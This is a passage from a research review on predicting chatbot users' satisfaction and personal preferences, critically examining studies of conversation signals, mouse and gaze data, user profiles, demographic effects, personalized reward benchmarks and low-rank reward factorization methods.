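Each pair consists of two whole conversations, often on different subjects, so features such as the number of turns don't cancel. The 68.20% accuracy doesn't measure how well TRACE would choose between two answers to one prompt, but the split shows that the patterns carry over to new users. Accuracy varied widely from user to user, so each average has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The first two results therefore can't be told apart, but the combination is clearly better than either.

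The size of the improvement is less certain. The two separate models disagreed on 38.7% of pairs. If the combined model kept their verdict wherever they agreed, it must have settled nearly 80% of the disagreements correctly, which is high given that each model is right about 70% of the time. Ties could explain this. The language model gives only whole numbers from 1 to 5, so it must often give two conversations the same score, and Gooding and Grefenstette don't explain how they counted those cases. If 20% of pairs were tied, breaking the ties with TRACE at its usual accuracy would add almost 14 percentage points to the language model's accuracy if each tie had counted as an error, but less than 4 if each had counted as half correct. The language model also had no training on these users' ratings, beyond some adjustment of its prompt.

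The patterns that predict satisfaction vary with the task. Ratings are about 0.11 points lower for each extra turn in troubleshooting conversations, but show no clear trend in brainstorming ones. The data contain only 176 brainstorming conversations, compared with 411 for troubleshooting, so a modest trend could have gone undetected. TRACE was more accurate than the transcript reader for creative tasks (74.4% against 67.5%) and less accurate for accessibility support (70.6% against 75.1%).

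The individual weights are a poor guide for design. Gooding and Grefenstette write that satisfaction rises when the user's messages stay close to the earlier conversation, but the fitted weight on that similarity is negative.

Many of these features can be calculated only after a conversation ends, so TRACE is more useful for auditing a chatbot than for guiding its responses. A developer could calculate some of them after every turn and transfer the user to a person when the chatbot starts repeating itself. Repetition could also help rank draft responses by how similar they are to earlier answers. Gooding and Grefenstette didn't test either use.

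### Mouse movements and gaze

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded how people read answers. Their dataset covers 59 crowdworkers and 1,336 questions about subjects from Wikipedia. For 695 of the questions, workers saw answers from two chatbots side by side and chose one. The website logged the mouse's position about ten times a second and used a webcam to estimate where the worker was looking.

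Reward models given only the question and answers predicted about 55% of the choices correctly. A random forest with mouse and gaze features reached 64%. Workers tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and read further into it. Mouse data helped most with long answers, because workers had to scroll, while gaze mattered more for short ones.

The gain is probably smaller than 9 points. Chang and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, but first picked the 50 most useful features with a random forest trained on all the data, including the choices later used for testing. With all features, accuracy was 60.7%. Each of these accuracies has a margin of error of at least 3.6 points. The folds also split the data by question, so unless every question from a worker's session stayed in one fold, the model may have learned the habits of workers who also appeared in the test data. Some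 features include the time when workers were giving their ratings, so they may record the mouse moving to register the choice.

Mouse and gaze data can't help choose between drafts because they are recorded only after the user sees a response, but they can supply labels when users don't click a feedback button. Chang and colleagues trained eight small language models on predicted preferences and had GPT-4.1-mini score the results from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.35 points when the predictions used mouse data without gaze, and by 0.12 when they came from a reward model that used only text.

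### Letting the task change the weights

The analyses by topic in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* suggest that the task changes how much some response features matter. Compared with other answers, those with hedging language had a 14% lower ratio of challenges to acceptances in technical help and a 9% higher ratio in writing tasks. Refusals nearly tripled the ratio when users were seeking information but had no clear effect in technical help. In both comparisons, the confidence intervals for the two topics don't overlap.

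An estimator could use this by giving hedging different weights for technical questions and writing. But hedging was not randomly assigned, and the kinds of question that got hedged answers may have differed between the two areas. The word patterns used to detect hedging were also right in only 72% of a small sample. Held-out choices between a hedged and an unhedged answer to the same prompt would be a much better test.

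Reasons for choosing an answer also vary by topic. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) analysed 18,319 Arena votes with a clear winner. They showed GPT-4o the prompt, both answers and the result, and asked it why the voter might have preferred the winner. They grouped GPT-4o's 4,469 distinct reasons and kept the 21 most common groups. Clarity applied to 48% of votes, thoroughness to 39%, accuracy to 29% and conciseness to 15%. Humour was almost never a reason in votes on computing but was one of the most distinctive reasons in the arts and humanities.

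In a check with 50 people, raters selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. They were explaining other people's votes, so this shows that the reasons are plausible, not that they motivated the voters. The frequencies also depend on the answers being compared, since two poems rarely differ in accuracy. Vodrahalli and colleagues offer good candidates for interaction terms, such as topic multiplied by humour, but an analyst still has to test whether those terms improve predictions. The prompt interactions in the Arena choice models are closer to such a test.

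### Context as text

A reward model can also take a description of the context as input along with the answer. Researchers then don't have to list every interaction term in advance, because the network can learn that "explain it to a child" raises the value of simple words, though it can also learn to ignore the description.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem into two steps: working out the context, then predicting the preference given that context. It proves that the total error is at most the sum of the errors from the two steps. Suppose a doctor values answer A 1.0 logits above answer B. If the model is told that the user is a doctor, it predicts a gap of 0.8, an error of 0.2. If it wrongly guesses that the user is a patient, it predicts −0.5. The total error is then 1.5, of which 1.3 comes from guessing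 the wrong context.

To test the second step, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of answers, each with two contexts that reversed which answer was better. Without the context, no model can do better than chance. An existing reward model picked the better answer 51.0% of the time without context and 86.7% with it, and fine-tuning on similar examples raised the second figure to 98.5%. This is evidence that a model can learn to use context, but not that it can predict real users' preferences, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the contexts to make the right choice clear.

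On 1,000 real Arena votes, the benefit almost disappeared. The votes came with no description of the context, so GPT-4 guessed one from the prompt and the two answers, which raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 had also seen which answer won, but a deployed system never has that information. A guess based on the prompt adds little that the reward model can't already infer, which suggests that the context has to come from elsewhere, such as the user's earlier messages.

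Reward models may also ignore context they are given. Pitis and colleagues told models to rate bad answers higher, which should have reversed the models' usual rankings. The original reward model still agreed with Arena voters 64.8% of the time, and the fine-tuned one 51.8%. Explicit instructions to use the context don't reliably fix this. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) gave a small reward model examples of a user's past choices and told it to pay attention to which answers the user had preferred. Accuracy rose from 53.3% to 54.0% on one dataset and fell from 60.5% to 58.8% on another.

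### Preferences that depend on the situation

Earlier conversations can show what a user wants, but only if the system picks out those that resemble the present one. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this. In one example, a researcher wants a paper to stress classical methods when working with one colleague and computational methods with another. The user reveals such preferences only indirectly, by criticising drafts.

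The benchmark has 756 simulated histories, each with eight past sessions and a new request. The model has to describe the preference that applies now. Precision is the share of its description that matches the true preference, and recall is the share of the true preference that it covers. The best of ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 49.1% precision and 64.6% recall. When given only the relevant sessions, it reached 69.6% precision and 84.5% recall. The other models generally improved by a similar amount or more.

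Finding the right sessions was therefore a large part of the difficulty. Among 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst descriptions, 86% used a preference from the wrong situation. Models also relied more on the most recent sessions. They did better when the user had changed their mind than when the history contained two conflicting situations, because the relevant sessions tended to come last after a change of mind. When Kim and colleagues stated the preference outright, almost every model's answers scored above 8.5 out of 10 for following it.

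This is a reason for an estimator to give more weight to a user's past choices in similar situations instead of averaging over their whole history. CUPID can't show how much that would improve predictions for real people, because a language model invented its users and gave them unusually specific preferences, and the models it tested date from early 2025 or before.

Newer models still have trouble with a related task. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model could see the user's preference but had to judge whether it applied. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The model should recommend hand-poured coffee if the user has enough credit on their wristband, and the self-service urn if that is all they can afford. Claude Opus 5 chose the right reply from a list in both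 situations, but when it wrote its own answer for the urn situation, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

Across 1,227 pairs of situations, models chose suitable replies for both situations in 23.6–66.4% of pairs. When they wrote their own answers, both were suitable in only 3.6–18.3% of pairs, and both followed the preference in 71–92%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two tests use different scoring rules and another language model judged the written answers. But when writing answers, models consistently follow a known preference even where it doesn't fit.

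Choosing among replies is closer to what an estimator does than writing one is. When Lu and colleagues told the models that a preference can be true without being applicable, Claude Opus 5 wrongly chose the reply based on the preference in 3.6% of cases instead of 11.5%. The same instruction had less effect when the models wrote their own answers. A developer might therefore get better results by generating several drafts and scoring how well each fits the situation than by asking for one well-judged answer, provided that at least one draft sets the preference aside.

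## Adding descriptions of the user

A new customer of the rail company's chatbot hasn't chosen between any answers yet, so an estimator can't learn that customer's tastes from past choices. But the company may know the customer's age, and the customer may have typed "keep it short" on a settings page. Descriptions like these take less effort to collect than dozens of choices and are available from the first message. Like other context features, they can help rank two answers only by changing the weight on some response feature.

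Chen and colleagues used PRISM to compare several kinds of user description on the same people and answers. Most made no detectable difference to pairwise accuracy, and demographics lowered it. Descriptions produce larger gains on two newer benchmarks, partly because their creators chose pairs where the preference depends more on the user.

### What PRISM participants told the researchers

Before talking to any chatbot, PRISM participants used sliders to show how much they cared about seven qualities in an answer: being factual, well written, safe, helpful, creative, in line with their values, and open to several viewpoints. They also described themselves and what they wanted from an AI in their own words. After each conversation, they rated the opening answer they had liked best on the same seven qualities, said how much each quality had influenced their choice, and wrote feedback, typically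 about 25 words.

Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 answers to opening prompts, rated by 1,396 participants, and measured twelve features of each answer. Seven were proxies for the qualities on the sliders, such as the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words for "factual and informative". The other five were length, lists and headings, positive tone, phrases that praise or reassure the user, and refusals or disclaimers.

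Length had the largest effect on ratings, although no slider covered it. Among answers to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. Relevance to the prompt added 3.7 points, lists and headings added 1.9, and refusals or disclaimers lowered ratings by 2.1. Cautionary phrases, used as a proxy for safety, made almost no difference.

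### The gain from each source

The pooled baseline is a linear model of the ratings with one set of weights for all participants, plus a constant for each chatbot and one for each position on the screen. It ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly, averaged over about 1,300 participants with at least four conversations. Chen and colleagues then added one source of information at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Change in pairwise accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
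|---|---|---|
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Priority sliders, applied to text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Reasons given in other conversations | −0.17 | −0.40 to 0.07 |
| Written self-description | −0.03 | −0.11 to 0.05 |
| Personal weights fitted to other conversations | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Priority sliders, applied to chatbots' reputations | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
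| Written wishes for an AI | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Personal liking for particular chatbots | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Concrete feedback in other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| A better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

"Concrete feedback" means comments about length, formatting or refusals. Its gain of 0.13 points is about one more correct pair in 770. It is the only personal source whose interval lies entirely above zero, but the researchers tested twelve personal additions. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one interval would still lie entirely above zero about one time in four.

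The better pooled model gained 1.11 points over the baseline. The baseline is trained to predict ratings, so it also fits the size of the gaps between answers, which doesn't matter for their order. Training a linear model on pairs instead added 0.35 points, and switching to gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, added another 0.76. Unlike a linear model, gradient boosting can learn that extra length helps a short answer more than a long one. Adding the priority sliders still didn't help, changing its accuracy by −0.07 points.

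Adding true information can lower accuracy because each combination of a personal attribute and a response feature needs its own weight, and the model fits some of those weights to chance patterns that don't recur in the held-out data. Age and education may still be related to taste despite the −0.55 for demographics, but with this much data, any real effects were too small to make up for the noise.

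### Why stated priorities predict so little

The sliders contained information about what participants liked, but not about the features that the software measured. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority on the sliders also rewarded it more in their ratings. When they measured the qualities with the text features, the average effect was 0.00 rating points for each standard deviation of priority. When they instead measured each quality by the chatbot's reputation for it, meaning how other participants had rated that chatbot's answers, the effect rose to 0.85 points (standard error 0.23).

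People who say they care about facts favour chatbots that others find factual. A chatbot with a good reputation for one quality tends to have a good reputation for all of them, so the researchers checked whether people with certain priorities just favour good chatbots in general. When they paired each priority with the reputation for a different quality, the average effect was −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the matching pairs in the same kind of model.

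The text features were poor measures of what readers perceive. The density of numbers and capitalised words was almost unrelated to how factual participants found an answer. Longer answers seemed more factual, but participants who put factuality first gave length no more weight than others. An estimator therefore can't infer a preference for longer answers from "I want facts", even though readers seem to judge informativeness partly by length.

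Chatbots' reputations average many people's opinions, so they contain less noise than a measurement of one answer, which may explain part of their advantage. But a chatbot's reputation is the same for all its answers, so it can't help choose between two drafts from that chatbot.

Other studies also suggest that people find it hard to describe their preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help, but it had almost no correlation with their choices. The effort a task required was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.60. Participants had ranked effort almost as high as urgency, so their main mistake was overrating urgency. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found that as few as two observed choices predicted people's preferences as well as their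 written instructions did. Many participants misjudged which method was more accurate. By contrast, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, found that explicit criteria, such as a desired tone, made a reward model's scores more accurate than a persona inferred from past choices alone.

### Requests for shorter or longer answers

Some comments, such as "too wordy", describe features that software can measure. Simple text rules identified 7% of PRISM participants as asking for shorter answers and 24% as asking for longer ones. The median answer was only 57 words long, which may explain why more people wanted longer answers.

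Users' requests about length were consistent with their ratings. Someone who had asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations, and never for longer ones, had a weight on length about 3.1 points lower than someone who had made no such requests, a difference of more than half the average weight of 5.6. The difference remained but fell to about 1.8 points when Chen and colleagues used only earlier conversations.

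Even a large change in one weight often doesn't change which of two answers scores higher. Suppose answer A is one standard deviation longer than answer B, while B is one standard deviation more relevant. The scores below use the average weights for a typical participant. For a participant who often asks for shorter answers, the weight on length drops to 2.5.

| Pair | Typical participant | Often asks for shorter answers |
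|---|---|---|
| A is longer, B is more relevant | A leads by 1.9 points | B leads by 1.2 points |
| The same, but A also has more lists and headings | A leads by 3.8 points | A leads by 0.7 points |

The request changes the prediction for the first pair but not the second. It matters only when the other features leave the two answers close together.

The gain of 0.13 points may underestimate how useful such comments are. An independent coder found that the text rules missed about four in five requests about length, and that about a quarter of their flags were wrong. A language model could probably find more of these requests, including indirect ones such as a request for more examples.

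### Stable tastes that short histories don't reveal

Unlike Arena, PRISM has several conversations from most participants, so Chen and colleagues could separate lasting differences between people from changes from one conversation to the next for the same person. The table gives the spread of each weight, measured in standard deviations of a person's ratings per standard deviation of the feature.

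| Feature | Spread between people | Spread between one person's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Lists and headings | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.00 | 0.16 |

About half of the variance in the weight on length comes from stable differences between participants. The average weight is 0.23 on this scale, so if the stable part follows a bell curve, about 9% of participants would usually prefer the shorter answer. Taste in lists and headings seems to depend almost entirely on the person, while the value of relevance depends on the conversation. The exact split is uncertain. A second method, which relies on fewer assumptions, gave an interval for length wide enough to include zero stable variation.

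People differ, but most participants had too few conversations for a reliable estimate of their individual weights. Chen and colleagues divided each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights from each. The two estimates had an average correlation of 0.021. In simulations with stable differences as large as the fitted ones, the correlation for length was still only 0.044, because each half had about three conversations, with four answers in each. If a standard formula for the reliability of longer tests applies here, two estimates of a person's weight on length would each need more than 60 conversations to reach a correlation of 0.5, but the median participant had six in total.

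This explains why personal weights didn't improve rankings. They did reduce the squared error of predicted ratings by 2.1 squared points (interval 0.6 to 3.7), a small improvement equal to well under 1% of the variation in ratings within conversations. One likely reason is that some people use the whole slider while others keep their ratings close together. Learning this about a person improves predictions of how far apart their ratings will be without changing which answer is predicted to come first.

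### Differences between demographic groups

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) has much more data on demographics. For the HUMAINE project, 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 chatbots. Each participant sent the same messages to two anonymous chatbots for at least three turns, then chose an overall winner or declared a tie. The researchers fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties and lets each chatbot's utility vary with the user's age, ethnicity and politics.

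Age made the most difference to chatbot rankings. A chatbot's rank in an age group was on average 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Older people also declared ties more often (12.5%, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group).

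These results are compatible with the drop in accuracy on PRISM, because a small change in votes can change a chatbot's rank. Many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight difference in taste could move one of them several places. Suppose younger users choose chatbot A over chatbot B 65% of the time and older users do so 55% of the time. A is the best guess for both groups, so knowing someone's age changes the predicted probability but not the pairwise accuracy. If the figures were 55% and 45%, and the groups were the same size, knowing age would raise accuracy from 50% to 55%. Petrova and colleagues found which chatbots suit which groups but didn't test predictions of individual votes, so we don't know how often age would help predict one person's choice.

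Developers sometimes skip the fitting and tell a language model to judge as a person of a certain age, gender or race would. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* by having 23 open-weight models rate how polite, intimate or offensive texts were. Without a description of the rater, the models came closest to the ratings of White and college-educated people. Adding demographics tended to bring the predictions closer to the real ratings of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, especially for offensiveness.

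In one example, two of four women rated a comment "not offensive at all", one put it in the middle of the scale and one called it very offensive. When the researchers told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that the rater was a woman, it gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%. Four raters are too few to describe women's opinions, but the example shows that a demographic prompt can hide disagreement within a group. Occhipinti and colleagues also cite evidence that people's past ratings or values predict their judgments better than demographics do.

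### Profiles built from a chatbot's logs

*UXBench Pro* uses the logs of a large Chinese AI assistant to build a profile with seven parts:

- how often the user likes or dislikes answers
- age
- the price of the user's device and other signs of wealth
- how heavily the user relies on AI
- stage of life, such as student, parent or retired
- type of region, from big city to rural
- education

Software turns the profile into a short description of the user, for example as a well-educated adult in a big city who uses AI often and tends to be critical. A reward model then takes this description as input, along with the conversation and both answers.

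The researchers trained the reward model on regenerated answers, assuming that the new answer was better than the one it replaced, which isn't always true. The 800 test pairs come from regenerated answers and side-by-side choices, with 200 pairs for each of four reasons why one answer might be better.

| Why the chosen answer was better | Accuracy without profile | Accuracy with profile | Human annotators |
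|---|---|---|---|
| It recognised the user's current state | 86.5% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| It understood an underlying need | 80.5% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| It suited the user's preferred style | 62.0% | 76.0% | 80.7% |
| It respected a long-term preference | 78.5% | 84.5% | 82.9% |
| All pairs | 76.9% | 81.9% | 82.7% |

The profile added 5 points overall, mostly from pairs that differed in style. When eighteen general-purpose language models acted as judges, the profile also improved accuracy on style pairs for all of them, but on average it slightly reduced accuracy on pairs about the user's state or needs.

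The annotators saw the conversation and the answers but not the profile, yet they did better on style pairs than the reward model did with the profile. Much of the information about style was therefore available without a profile, and the reward model had not used it. As on PRISM, using a better pooled model helped more than adding personal information. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same kind of regenerated answers reached 59.5%, about 17 points below the model that read both answers together.

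The reward model responds to the content of the user profile. Replacing the profile with meaningless text changed the model's accuracy by only 0.1 points, while reversing all seven parts of the profile changed it by 7.3 points. On style pairs, the reversal changed accuracy by 17.4 points. Changing only the user's expertise had a large effect on style pairs, and changing only the region had almost none. But a stricter test on 258 pairs found no significant evidence that the model interprets technical skill correctly.

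In another experiment, seven chatbots answered the same requests with and without the user's profile, and the reward model chose between the two answers. It chose the answer written without the profile 62.5% of the time when it did not have the profile itself, and 54.8% of the time when it did. With a scrambled profile, this drop was 57% smaller, so about 4 of the 8 points came from having the right profile and the rest came from having any profile at all.

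Answers personalised with a user profile did better at the start of a conversation. The reward model rated the personalised answer higher about half the time (50.2%) when there was no earlier dialogue, 41.2% of the time when there was some, and 39.6% after four or more turns. Personalised answers did better for users with a record of frequent or critical feedback, winning more than 60% of the time, and worse for silent users, at 39.5%. These figures are a model's predictions of what users would prefer, not the users' own choices.

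The way chatbots used the profile may have been part of the problem. Most wrote shorter answers when they had it, and those that shortened their answers most did worst. A profile can help predict which answer someone will like and still lead a chatbot to write a worse answer.

### Answers written to fit one person

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) created pairs of answers in which the preferred one always depends on what the user wants. They started with 2,830 questions from different people, each with a list of about five things the person wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the list and another that avoided it. The first counts as the preferred answer, although the person who asked never chose between them.

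Many reward models that received no information about the user scored around 70% on such pairs, although 50% might seem to be the limit without that information. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 72–76% depending on the subject, and 98–99% when it received the list itself.

Ma and colleagues explain that personal wishes often overlap with what most people would want. In one case, a user with a problem at work wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor. One answer gave that advice, and the other moved on to technical matters. Even without any information about the user, a general reward model can score the first answer higher because that answer deals with the problem.

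The two sets of answers also differed in general quality. On a five-point scale, annotators rated the preferred answers 4.9–5.0 for helpfulness and the others 4.3–4.6. Simple classifiers that used only style features, such as sentence length or common function words, identified the preferred answer 61–65% of the time. Rewriting all the answers in different words changed the reward models' accuracy by no more than about 2 points, so style probably isn't the main reason for their success. But a score of 70% on this benchmark isn't evidence that a model has learned anything about individual users.

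Giving reward models a person's earlier questions lowered their accuracy. They did better when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of what the person probably wanted from the current answer, and in some cases they were more accurate than with no information about the person. The earlier questions don't show what matters for the current one, and general reward models aren't trained to work that out.

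Training with a written description of the user improved accuracy in 12 of 15 tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter model. In every subject, the most accurate of these trained models was a 3-billion-parameter model without the description.

### How the choice of pairs affects the gain

A description can improve pairwise accuracy only when it changes which answer the estimator puts first. Let s be the share of pairs in which it does so, and let p be the share of those changes that are correct. The old prediction was right in the other 1 − p, so leaving ties aside,

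Gain = s × p − s × (1 − p) = s × (2p − 1)

If a description changes the predicted order in 5% of pairs and 60% of the changes are correct, accuracy rises by 1 percentage point. How researchers choose their pairs strongly affects the share whose predicted order changes.

| Source of the pairs | How often the user's tastes are likely to decide | Accuracy without personal information | Accuracy with it |
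|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM ratings of different chatbots' answers | Seldom, because quality and length often decide | 65.8% | 65.9% with the best source |
| Chatbot logs, with 200 pairs for each of four reasons | Often in style pairs, seldom in the first two groups | 76.9% | 81.9% with a profile |
| Answers written to cover or avoid a user's wishes | In every pair, by design | 72–76% for the best model | 98–99% with the list of wishes |

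In the second test, half the pairs are about style or long-term preferences because the researchers wanted equal groups. If each of those two groups made up 10% of everyday choices instead of 25%, and the other pairs showed no gain, the same improvements would add only 2 points overall. In the third test, the 98–99% comes from knowing what someone wanted from that answer. This information is closer to a more detailed prompt than to a profile, and a developer would rarely have it.

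The choice of pairs probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Chen and colleagues' linear model could relate most descriptions only to features they had measured, whereas a language model can connect "retired, light user of AI" with jargon or an unexplained abbreviation. PRISM's short answers from 2023 also left less room for differences in style. To separate these explanations, researchers could test one reward model with the same kind of profile on a random sample of users' choices and on a set selected for differences in style.

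Before collecting labels for a large test, a developer can do a simpler check by scoring a random sample of real answer pairs with and without the description and counting how often the higher-scoring answer changes. If it changes in 2% of pairs, the description can't add more than 2 percentage points of accuracy, even if every change is correct.

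## Learning a user's tastes from past choices

Once a returning customer has chosen between a few pairs of answers, the rail company can fit personal weights to those choices. In simulations, these weights make a chatbot's answers much more appealing to individual users. In the best-controlled test so far, they did not improve predictions of real people's held-out choices.

### Shared directions and personal weights

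Forty choices can't determine a personal weight for each of the thousands of numbers in an embedding. Most recent methods therefore assume that tastes vary in only a few ways, and identify those ways from all users' choices. The common design has five steps.

1. **Embed the answers.** A language model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding.
2. **Learn shared reward directions.** The analyst fits a handful of formulas, perhaps eight, that each turn the embedding into one score. One might favour formal answers and another short ones.
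3. **Give each user a short list of weights.** A user's utility for an answer is the weighted sum of its shared scores.
4. **Shrink the weights towards the population.** A penalty keeps a user's weights close to the average unless that user's choices provide enough evidence against it.
5. **Adapt to a new user.** The analyst freezes the shared directions and fits only the new user's weights, using that user's first few choices.

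With K shared scores r₁ to r_K, the formula is

U = (w₁ + δ₁) × r₁ + … + (w_K + δ_K) × r_K

where each w is the population's average weight and each δ is one user's deviation from it. Setting every δ to zero gives a pooled model, so an analyst can measure exactly what the personal part adds.

Suppose there are two directions, detail and plain language, with average weights of 1.0 and 0.6. Answer A scores 1.0 for detail and 0 for plain language, while answer B scores 0.2 and 0.9. For the average user, A has a utility of 1.00 and B has 0.74. A user with small deviations of −0.3 and +0.3 has weights of 0.7 and 0.9, which reverse the order by giving A 0.70 and B 0.95.

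The individual directions have no fixed meaning. Eldagla and colleagues show that an analyst can mix them and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any prediction. Even if the highest-scoring answers along one direction look formal, for example, that direction isn't evidence that users differ in formality.

Fitting the directions and weights together is also less stable than ordinary logistic regression, because the model multiplies one by the other and the fit can reach different solutions depending on where it starts. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) starts the fit from a simple factorisation of the table of who chose what, and penalises large user weights. Without either measure, its results varied more from run to run. New users don't have this problem, because the directions are already fixed and fitting the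 weights is an ordinary logistic regression.

### How far to trust ten choices

Take the Arena estimates for length: an average weight of 0.39 logits and a spread of 0.30 across users. A new user sees ten pairs that differ only in length, by one standard deviation, and picks the shorter answer seven times. On their own, those choices imply a weight of ln(3/7) = −0.85, which would be extremely rare in this population. Shrinkage finds the weight b that minimises

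Σ ln(1 + exp(−d)) + (b − 0.39)² / (2 × 0.30²)

The estimator minimizes the usual loss on the user's choices plus a penalty that grows as the weight moves away from the average. The resulting weight is 0.17, so the estimator still gives the longer answer a 54% chance of being chosen. If the user picks the shorter answer in 28 of 40 such pairs, the weight falls to −0.17 and the chance to 46%.

The target of the shrinkage also affects how a method scores answers for a new user. Eldagla and colleagues shrink a user's deviations to zero, so they treat a user with no history as having average tastes. Shenfeld and colleagues shrink the weights themselves to zero, so their formula gives every answer the same score until the user has made some choices.

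Forty ordinary comparisons also contain less information than the length example suggests, because some of the features users disagree about most are rare. In the Arena data, only 6% of answers contain a table and 4% contain a link. If the two answers in a pair are independent, about four or five of the 40 comparisons have a table in only one answer, and about three have a link in only one.

A platform can learn a user's tastes faster by choosing which responses the user compares. Shenfeld and colleagues give each user the pair whose predicted outcome is most sensitive to the remaining uncertainty in that user's weights. In their tests, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 chosen at random.

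A system can also start from a better picture of the population, such as the mixture of typical taste patterns that Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) learn from earlier users' sessions in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*. Their tutoring system shows each student two answers, selected from six teaching styles, to each of 24 questions. They measured how far the utility of both answers fell short of the best one available. Compared with random pairs, their method removed 44–48% of the avoidable shortfall on new students and topics. That was a little over half of what the best fixed weights for each student, chosen in hindsight, could remove. A language model played all the students, and their tastes stayed fixed throughout the session by design.

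*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for storing each user's weights as a single estimate. A user with three past choices can have the same estimate as a user with 300, although the estimate based on 300 choices is far more reliable. Tracking the uncertainty would let an estimator rely on personal weights only when there is good evidence for them.

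### Five ways to represent a user

LoRe (low-rank reward modelling) and Shenfeld and colleagues' PReF follow the design above. Variational preference learning (VPL) and PAL, a framework for "pluralistic alignment", represent the user differently. P-GenRM, which Zhang and colleagues built at Alibaba, represents the user in words.

| Method | What stands for the user | How it adapts to a new user |
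|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Weights on shared directions, none negative, adding up to one | Fits the weights to the user's choices |
| PReF | Weights of either sign | Picks informative comparisons, then fits the weights |
| VPL | A list of numbers that a neural network computes from the user's choices | Runs the same network on the new choices |
| PAL | An ideal point; an answer's utility depends on how close it is | Places the user among shared prototype points |
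| P-GenRM | A written persona and a list of scoring criteria | Writes both from past choices, and can add scores based on similar users |

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) has the largest reported gain on real people's choices. It learned the shared directions from half of its PRISM participants and adapted to the other half with about four choices each. Its reported accuracy for the new users was 71.0%, compared with 61.0% for a pooled Bradley–Terry model, 59.0% for PAL and 58.2% for VPL.

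The published 71.0% figure is not reliable. The LoRe team told Eldagla and colleagues privately that the formatting bug in its published code, which revealed the rejected answers, had affected its results. When Eldagla and colleagues fixed the bug, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%. Since they didn't start from 71.0%, it isn't clear how much the bug added to the published figure. They also found that the code used a column from an internal layer of the network instead of the reward model's scoring weights.

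Bose and colleagues also tested 40 paid workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, using 50 choices to adapt to each new worker. When they trained on 100 choices from each of the other workers, LoRe reached 66.2% and the pooled model 60.0%. With 150 choices, they reached 66.7% and 64.3%. LoRe's advantage shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 as the pooled model improved, so some of the original gain probably came from a weak baseline. Eldagla and colleagues didn't rerun this experiment.

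Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer picked the answer they preferred in 15 pairs so that the system could learn their tastes, then judged 15 more pairs, each containing GPT-4o's default answer and a personalised version. The personalised answer won 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57–77%. This is good evidence that people preferred the personalised answers, but the study didn't compare them with answers personalised for somebody else, so some of the changes may have appealed to the volunteers in general.

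Shenfeld and colleagues' PRISM results are much weaker evidence about people. The method needs several users to judge each pair of answers, but PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so they rarely judged the same answers. The researchers used language models to supply the missing judgments. The method's high scores on those data therefore measure how well it recovers tastes simulated by a language model.

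Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on two sets of choices, one from Arena and one from PRISM. Other researchers had filtered both sets to favour personal differences. The figures below are for models with 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Arena subset | PRISM subset |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Pooled Bradley–Terry reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
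| P-GenRM, averaging many scores | 75.9% | 68.1% |

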